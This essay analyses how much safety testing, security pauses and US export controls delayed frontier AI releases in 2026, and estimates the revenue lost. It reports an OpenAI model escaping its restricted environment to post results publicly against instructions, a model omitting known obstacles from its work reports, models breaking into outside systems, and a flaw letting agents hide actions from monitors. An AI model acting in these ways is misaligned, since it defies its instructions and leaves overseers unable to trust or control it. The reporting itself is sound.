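The extra weeks seem to have brought the model's behaviour back to the earlier standard without improving it much. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. He thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because he expects the problem to get harder and the tests to become more misleading. If he is right, later models will take longer to fix,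 or OpenAI will release them with larger faults.

Some faults don't appear in tests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could also post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this persistence, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It restored limited access after replaying some of the old sessions to check that the monitor worked.

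OpenAI didn't say how long this took. It's also unclear whether researchers needed that model to develop the next one. If they did, the pause slowed development directly, but if they could use a slightly older model, they lost only the newer model's advantage over it.

### Security work and repairs

OpenAI's delays that summer had two causes. In July, models it was testing broke into another company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level, even during development.

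After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then examined each kind of work separately before letting it restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. Models often write and run code during RL, so engineers could hardly continue the training safely until they had rebuilt the systems that ran the code.

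From 7 August, the company also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Eleven days later, "a significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems. The engineers were moving safety and alignment work first, so capability work had to wait.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model was probably the first time the public had seen a leading developer slow a model's release specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. OpenAI appears to have made the decision itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

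OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Part of the delay came from the pause after the break-in and part from extra time making sure the launch was safe. The spokesperson did not give the original date. If OpenAI could otherwise have released Astra on 7 August, the delay after that date was just under four weeks, but the company may have planned a later launch, or an earlier one that the July pause had already ruled out.

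OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

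This pause was short, but the repairs may have been incomplete, and a company that restarts quickly may have to stop again. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

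Anthropic's longest known delay, to pre-training, came from protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. The delay had little to do with testing. Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if a rival got the weights, so even a company that cared nothing about catastrophic risk might have accepted some of the delay.

Anthropic's other pauses followed tests in which four of its models got into outside computer systems. The company set aside the riskier RL tasks and suspended some of its pre-release hacking tests, NDTV reported. If it has to complete those tests before a release, the release may be late even though the model's training was never interrupted.

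I think some of the time OpenAI lost to repairs should be attributed to the accident rather than to safety work. Similarly, when a factory closes after a fire, the lost production is due to the fire, not to the sprinklers the owner installs before reopening. But the July break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, so the delay was partly due to testing. OpenAI would also have needed better isolation eventually, and building it earlier would have taken time too.

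In August 2026, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. That may be true, but Anthropic later disclosed a delay to pre-training, which weakens the suggestion that good preparation makes such delays unnecessary.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in the same article that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that definition, nobody can know in advance how long a delay will last. It could shrink as engineers get used to the work, or grow as models get better at finding flaws.

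### Whether the next model was late

The best evidence that safety work delayed a later model comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The company said it had held back certain larger RL runs "for future versions of Astra" for longer than the two-week pause, while it raised the safety and security standards for the systems those runs would use. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

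The large run was already on hold on 18 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. If it began when OpenAI discovered the break-in on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

A run that starts 39 days late may finish less than 39 days late. If engineers planned to start on 20 July but wouldn't have had all the training tasks ready until 10 August, the hold would have delayed them by 18 days. They could also have used the wait to improve the run, since OpenAI kept smaller training and tests going. Its August step was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

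A pause could also delay research by more than its own length. Engineers who spend August rebuilding secure environments aren't preparing the next run, so they still have to do that work when the pause ends. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a figure in days.

Adding up the announced pauses would exaggerate the time lost. The hold on the large run lasted 39 days if counted from 20 July, Astra's release came 27 days after the 7 August announcement, the RL pause lasted 14 days, and the September pause lasted 11. These total 91 days, but the first three periods overlap, so all four cover only 56 calendar days. For much of that time, OpenAI had stopped only part of its work.

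A pause makes a model late only if the model had to wait for it to end. A later version of Astra that needed the large run and was then held up for the whole September pause would be up to 50 days late. A version that was waiting for something else during both periods might not be late at all. The delay to OpenAI's next few models is probably between these, and closer to a few weeks than to zero, because RL is a required stage and the company held up its biggest run.

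Anthropic's delay to pre-training may have had a more direct effect, because every later stage depends on it. A month lost there is likely to delay the finished model by about a month, unless the chips or data were also late. The effect may not be visible yet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes upgrades to existing models, which Anthropic probably built on earlier pre-training.

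### What safety work uses besides time

Safety work also uses chips, money and staff, and these costs slow development a little even when nobody announces a pause.

In the sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety. The share was 12% within AI-driven research and development, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus. The company spent an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If the sample week was typical and the 6% share applied to all of that spending, safety used about $360 million of compute in those six months.

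That is a lot of money, but it added little delay. If Anthropic had moved all the safety compute to capability research, that research would have had about 6.4% more compute. On Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute, the company would have finished six months of work five to six days sooner. If research speeds up in direct proportion to compute, it would have finished 11 days sooner, which is the length of OpenAI's September pause. Both figures overstate the delay from testing alone because they include all safety research.

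OpenAI's new monitoring may add more overhead. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The system alerts staff to any likely breach of an important security boundary, and they should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between types of work.

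How much monitoring slows a training run depends on how much of the run is inference. RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt many tasks. Suppose inference takes half of the compute in a 60-day run and OpenAI monitors all of it. The run then needs 10% more compute and takes 66 days on the same chips. Six days is shorter than any of OpenAI's announced pauses of known length, but the delay recurs with every run, so five such runs would add a month.

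Investigating the July break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, according to experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost far more than the investigation, about $100 million at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI probably used at least some of the chips for other work, so its loss was the difference in value between that work and the planned training.

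Staff time is probably scarcer than compute during such a pause, but neither company has published figures for it. A pause might help a developer keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had already lost several senior safety staff, and replacing experienced people can take longer than two weeks of repairs.

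### The gaps between releases

If safety work had added months to the development cycle, one might expect longer gaps between releases in 2026 than in 2025. The table compares the announcement dates of some releases of each company's most capable models.

| Developer and year | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3 | GPT-5 | 113 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
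| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 |

The pauses didn't stop either company from releasing new models at roughly its usual pace. OpenAI averaged 80 days between releases in these 2025 examples, and its customers waited 75 days between the two Astra models. Anthropic's average fell from 93 days to 77.

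A release can be late even when the gap between versions looks normal. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, it would have followed GPT-6 Astra by only six weeks. Cancelling that release stretched the wait to nearly 11 weeks, which still looks normal next to 2025 because the company had planned to go faster. Version numbers are also a poor measure of progress, because a developer whose next big model is late can keep the interval short by releasing a minor upgrade of the old one.

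### Why a steady trend can hide a delay

Measures of what models can do avoid the problem with version numbers. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it also estimated a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress was evidently still fast, which could support the view that development continues regardless of safety testing and pauses.

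It is weak support, because those data end two days before Astra came out and a month before OpenAI restarted training after the September pause. Most models that the pauses delayed would appear after the data end.

The effect would also be hard to see in a graph. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, a model released a month late leaves it 1.25 points lower at that moment than it would have been. A single five-week delay to all progress would reduce average growth over two years from 15 points a year to about 14.3. Epoch's two estimates differ by more than this reduction, partly because they cover different periods.

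A larger delay could also fail to show in the trend if something else sped up development. Suppose AI assistance and larger data centres would have raised progress from 15 to 18 points a year, but pauses kept it at 15. The trend would look unchanged even though the pauses had cut progress by a sixth. Both companies say AI does a growing share of their research, so some acceleration in 2026 is plausible. Measuring the delay would require knowing how fast progress would have been without the pauses, which the trend alone doesn't show.

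The index also tracks the best score from any developer. If OpenAI releases a model six weeks late and Anthropic releases an equally strong one in the meantime, the best score still rises almost on schedule, although OpenAI has lost six weeks. Steady growth in the best score would therefore be evidence that one developer's pause doesn't slow the whole industry, but not that the pause didn't set that developer back.

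A drop in the trend wouldn't prove that safety work was responsible either. Chips might have arrived late, a research idea might have failed, or the tests might have become too easy to show further improvement.

### What records would settle the matter

Developers could work out most of the added time from their own records. For each large training run, they would need to give the planned start date, the actual start date, and the last thing the run had to wait for. If OpenAI's large run was otherwise ready on 5 August and waited only for secure systems until 28 August, safety and security work delayed it by 23 days. If the chips weren't free until 25 August, that work delayed it by only three days.

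The useful dates for each release are when the model was ready apart from its safety tests, when those tests ended, and when the company began selling it. A separate record of time spent fixing faults would show whether a delay came from the testing itself or from repairing problems it found. Developers would also have to report which engineers they moved from the next model to safety work, for how long, and how they used the chips in the meantime.

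Companies may not want to publish such records, because rivals could learn their plans from them. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, could check the records and publish only the number of days lost to each cause. They would have to cover several models from more than one developer, since an unusual accident might have delayed any single run. They would also need to get the planned dates before a pause began, because a company that sets its schedule afterwards can make almost any delay look large or small.

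## How much delay governments add

Developers chose all the pauses described so far. Governments can add more by reviewing a model before release or ordering it off the market afterwards. Some people expect official review to add little delay, because developers test their models anyway and officials can test at the same time. Others expect it to add waits that no company would have chosen. People also disagree about whether the harm comes from the wait itself or from companies not knowing when officials will act or what would satisfy them.

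The clearest case so far is the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, which kept the model off sale for about 18 days in June 2026. That is within the range of delays developers imposed on themselves that year.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

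According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic's staff try to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They spent thousands of hours in total and found no method that defeated the safeguards broadly.

After the launch, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a narrower method. They worded their prompts so that Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, and that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

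At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model, including its own employees. Bloomberg obtained the letter and reported that it threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

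The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amodei reportedly argued in several calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. If Sacks is right, Anthropic might have avoided the order by making the repair it later made, and some of the 18 days would be due to its own decision.

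They also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

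The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and wrote in a post that a licence was "no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

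Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. The suspension took up a little over a fifth of Fable 5's time as the company's newest model for general use. Customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 during the suspension, which limited the lost sales.

The order could also have slowed research directly, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter of 26 June exempted them, but only for Mythos 5. So for two weeks, some of the people building the next model couldn't lawfully use the best existing one without a licence. Anthropic hasn't said how many people this affected or how much work they lost.

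### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential way to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that foreign military intelligence services might use.

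Neither fits the order well. The regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software on a remote computer is not an export if the customer never receives the technology itself. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it didn't have that power.

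The government could have argued that access might eventually transfer some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not an export, even though someone can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

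No court had approved the theory when the government withdrew the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. A company facing a similar order could also sue, but a model that earns most of its premium in a few months may be out of date before a judge decides.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent the department twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests the decision relied on, whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process that they said the law required. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge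 of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to, and whether rivals held back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method that Amazon reported in more than 99% of attempts, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had already made Fable's safeguards stricter than those of any earlier model, and many users had complained. So the episode still affected customers after the model returned, because the product was somewhat less useful.

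Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Its technical staff will work with the government's testers, and it will set aside "a significant compute allocation" for their research. Anthropic draws these staff and chips from the same limited supply it uses to build its next model, but it gave no amounts. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the 26 June letter added that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details.

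Some people expected the suspension to slow Anthropic's rivals too. Roytburg quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who saw a "chilling effect" on research. Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, but he gave no evidence from inside OpenAI. He also expected Anthropic's dispute to end within 48 hours, but it lasted another two weeks.

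As Ball noted, OpenAI appeared to restrict its next release at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, calling this a "short-term step" towards general release in the following weeks. This partly supports Linthicum, but agreeing to a request is different from holding back on one's own out of fear. OpenAI also had a reason to cooperate, having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

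Later releases give his prediction little support. Fable 5.1 came out after a normal interval, and OpenAI gave its own security reasons for delaying GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the company could tell whether fear of an export order added a few days to that delay.

### A voluntary wait of up to 30 days

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to their models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability, according to its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

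The 30-day period comes before the model's release to "other trusted partners", not its release to the public. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. A developer that follows the order fully could therefore wait 30 days, give the model to trusted partners, and release it to ordinary customers some weeks later.

The delay a government review adds depends on when it starts. Suppose a developer needs 20 days for its own final tests. If it gives officials the model on the first day, a 30-day review adds ten days. If it finishes its own tests first, the review adds all 30. If its tests took six weeks instead, a review that started at the same time would add nothing. But officials may also want to test the safeguards, as Anthropic has promised they can, and a developer often finishes those last. That would push the review towards the end of the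 schedule, where it adds the most delay.

Although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 less than two weeks later. The two can both be lawful because the disclaimer limits only one section of the order and the department used a different law. Developers can still decline the review, but after the Fable case they know the government may order a model off the market after launch, which makes the review less voluntary in practice than it looks.

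In August, companies that met at the White House agreed to a framework for carrying out the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, so most of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Because the framework leaves out open models, closed models could still lose sales to them while their developers all wait.

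The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal. The argument for keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability what the government worries about, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold.

### What the other rules can do

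Most of the other rules require companies to write documents, report accidents or hire auditors. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Withdrawn for Fable 5; legal basis untested | Can stop it, with no time limit |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
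| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No wait; audits and internal controls |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer must publish a report by the time of release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Paperwork and accident reports |
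| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Probably no wait for individual models |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand to Anthropic | Made in October 2026 | None directly |

The European Union has the strongest of these powers outside the United States. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the law's threshold or learning that they will. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can respond by releasing a model later in Europe than elsewhere, which costs it European sales but doesn't delay the release for its other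 customers.

Before the EU law existed, Italy showed what such a stop might look like. Its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. The block lasted about ten days longer than the Fable suspension but affected only one country. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the block began.

In the American states, the trend has been towards disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours. The New York legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. The audits in Illinois could delay later launches if an auditor finds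 a serious fault that the company has to fix. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its own procedures need not delay any particular model.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to similar controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No deadline applies to an individual release. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer that skipped the audit might therefore find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

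The FTC enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Answering its demands for information takes up the time of lawyers and some engineers, but Anthropic can keep releasing models in the meantime. An investigation can also end with an order to delete models. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. No frontier developer has received a similar order.

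### A known wait or an unknown one

A fixed delay can cost a company more in sales than an uncertain one of the same average length, although people often say that uncertainty costs more. Suppose a developer can sell each model at a premium for six months, and a rule delays each release by 30 days while rivals keep to their schedules. The developer loses a sixth of its premium sales each time. Now suppose that instead of the fixed delay, each model has a one in ten chance of an order that keeps it off the market for 300 days. The average delay is still 30 days, but the order can't cost the developer more than the full six months of premium sales, so the average loss is only a tenth.

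An unexpected order does harm beyond the delay. A business that has built its software around a model may have to rebuild it within hours, and may choose another supplier next time. If the developer knows how long the wait will be, it can tell customers the later launch date and plan its chip orders around it. A small chance of losing all the sales from a new model is harder to plan for, especially for a company with large bills. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order worried developers and their customers.

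Anthropic has objected more to the process than to the government having the power. In its 12 June statement, the company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also claimed that if officials recalled models for every narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. This could well be true if officials applied the standard literally, since no developer can prevent every bypass. But they haven't applied it that way, and the government returned Fable 5 to the market even though Anthropic still said perfect resistance was probably impossible.

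### Evidence from medical devices and drugs

AI has had too few official reviews for anyone to measure how unclear rules affect waiting times, but economists have measured this in medicine. Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), studied about three decades of US approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants. She compared how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve the first device of each type with its approval times for later ones.

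The first device of a type waited 34% longer for approval than later ones, or 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of that length cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. She found that the time needed to understand a new technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted, so much of the extra wait seems to have come from companies and officials having to work out the requirements as they went along. Small companies were also less likely to make the first device of a type, perhaps because the delay was harder for them to afford.

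Earlier studies of drugs found the opposite, with regulators approving the first drug for a condition faster than later ones. Whether being first means a longer wait may therefore depend on how officials set priorities.

Stern's result gives some support to Anthropic's complaint. Fable 5 was the first model to face an export-control order, and nobody had published what would satisfy the department. If reviews of AI work like reviews of medical devices, clear criteria would shorten later reviews without making the tests easier. Keeping the framework secret would lengthen them, mostly for small developers that weren't in the meetings.

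In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied how the length of trials affects what companies develop. They used cancer trials, which take longer when patients live longer, because researchers have to wait to see whether a drug extends patients' lives. One trial for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, while one for early prostate cancer followed them for 9.1 years.

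They compared survival rates with the number of trials for each type and stage of cancer from 1973 to 2011. Cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. Companies might have preferred late-stage cancers for other reasons, such as patients being more willing to try a new drug. To check, the economists looked at blood cancers, where the FDA often accepts earlier signs of success, such as changes in the blood, so trials needn't wait for survival results. They found no such decline there. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shift away from long trials.

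If AI developers respond in the same way, a long review would change which models they build as well as when they sell them. The US framework selects models by their hacking ability, so a developer might put more money into models that stay below the threshold, or use its strongest models only internally. That could improve safety if it discourages dangerous abilities, but it would also widen the gap between internal and public models.

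The numbers don't carry over to AI, mainly because AI models have much shorter product lives. A 7.2-month wait would be longer than a six-month sales window. A one-month delay would take up about 17% of that window, but less than 1% of a drug company's ten years of protected sales. However, a drug's patent usually runs for 20 years from filing, so a long trial uses up protected time even if every rival faces an equally long one. AI models have no such fixed term, so a wait that every developer shares needn't shorten their sales windows.

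The FDA also requires approval before anyone can sell a high-risk device or a new drug. The United States and the EU have no such general rule for AI models. Officials choose which models to examine, probably the ones that worry them most, and those might have come out late anyway because their developers were worried too. Stern didn't have this problem, but a study of AI releases would have to account for it.

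## How much revenue delayed and restricted models have lost

People who think that lost sales slow the next model usually count a withheld model's sales as permanently lost. Critics reply that many customers buy later, or use the developer's other models while they wait. Some customers go to a rival instead, so the developer loses the sale but the industry doesn't, and the money may help pay for the rival's next model.

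The public figures for 2026 fit the critics' view somewhat better, at least for short restrictions. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in a quarter when its best model was on general sale for only three days. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 probably cost the company well under $3 billion in sales while it lasted. But revenue can grow quickly even when a company loses a lot of sales, and the published accounts aren't detailed enough to rule that out.

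### Why the accounts don't show the loss

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day in revenue from its old model and would earn $120 million if it also sold its new one. Each day of delay costs it $20 million, but its accounts show only the $100 million. The $120 million has to be estimated, because it depends on what customers would have done with a model they couldn't buy.

The new model's later sales are also a poor measure of the revenue lost to a delay. It might bring in $90 million of the $120 million, but mostly from customers who would otherwise have used the old model, so counting the whole $90 million as the daily cost of the delay would overstate that cost more than fourfold.

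A chip shortage can reduce the loss further, because the developer can use the chips freed by holding back a model to sell more of an older one. Anthropic was still short of chips in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid extra for $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

### Two months of Claude Mythos Preview

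In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of users under its Project Glasswing programme because it feared misuse. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, according to Sureka's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*. For most customers, the restriction therefore only delayed access to a comparable model.

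Anthropic has continued to sell a restricted version since then. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic sold Mythos 5 to approved biology researchers and to selected partners such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike.

The restriction did no visible harm to Anthropic's business. In April, the company overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 June until the evening of 12 June, so the general public could buy a model of this class for only about three of the quarter's 91 days.

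Anthropic had other new models to sell, but it might have grown even faster if it had also sold Mythos Preview widely. If general access would have raised revenue by 10% for two months of that quarter, the company gave up about $0.8 billion, and if by 30%, about $2.3 billion. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone, in which case the loss could be close to zero.

### GPT-6 Astra without its hacking features

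OpenAI chose a narrower limit for GPT-6 Astra. It began selling the model in September 2026 but, as Forlini reported, limited access to the advanced hacking features. Companies can still buy Astra for ordinary programming, but a firm that tests its clients' defences by breaking into their systems may find the public version much less useful, because it refuses advanced hacking requests.

Fable 5's safeguards pass risky requests about hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Dataconomy. The share of revenue affected could be higher, because some of these sessions may be long. If they used four times as much text as the others, 5% of sessions would account for about 17% of usage. But Anthropic doesn't necessarily lose the whole sale, because a customer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer.

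A refusal costs OpenAI more revenue than a weaker answer would, because the customer may take the job elsewhere. The loss is still probably small compared with what OpenAI would lose by withholding the entire model. It could grow if customers find refusals unpredictable and move their ordinary work to another supplier too.

### A ceiling for the Fable 5 suspension

The US government's order kept Fable 5 off sale for about 18 days in June. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $47 billion before the suspension and $65 billion later in the summer, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. At those rates, the whole company would take in between $2.3 billion and $3.2 billion in 18 days. That range is an upper limit on the lost revenue, not an estimate of it, because it assumes that Anthropic sold nothing while Fable 5 was unavailable.

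Anthropic also sold other models, and many customers had already agreed to pay a fixed amount. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used, according to The Indian Express (2026). If the other 20% kept coming in, the ceiling on lost revenue falls to between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion.

Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 beat by just over 10% on some important tests of programming and office work. Suppose Fable 5 would have earned 40% of Anthropic's revenue in those 18 days, and customers spent three quarters of that money on Anthropic's other models instead. Anthropic would then have lost a tenth of its revenue for the period, or between $230 million and $320 million. Neither share is public, but the loss would come close to the ceiling only under rather extreme assumptions.

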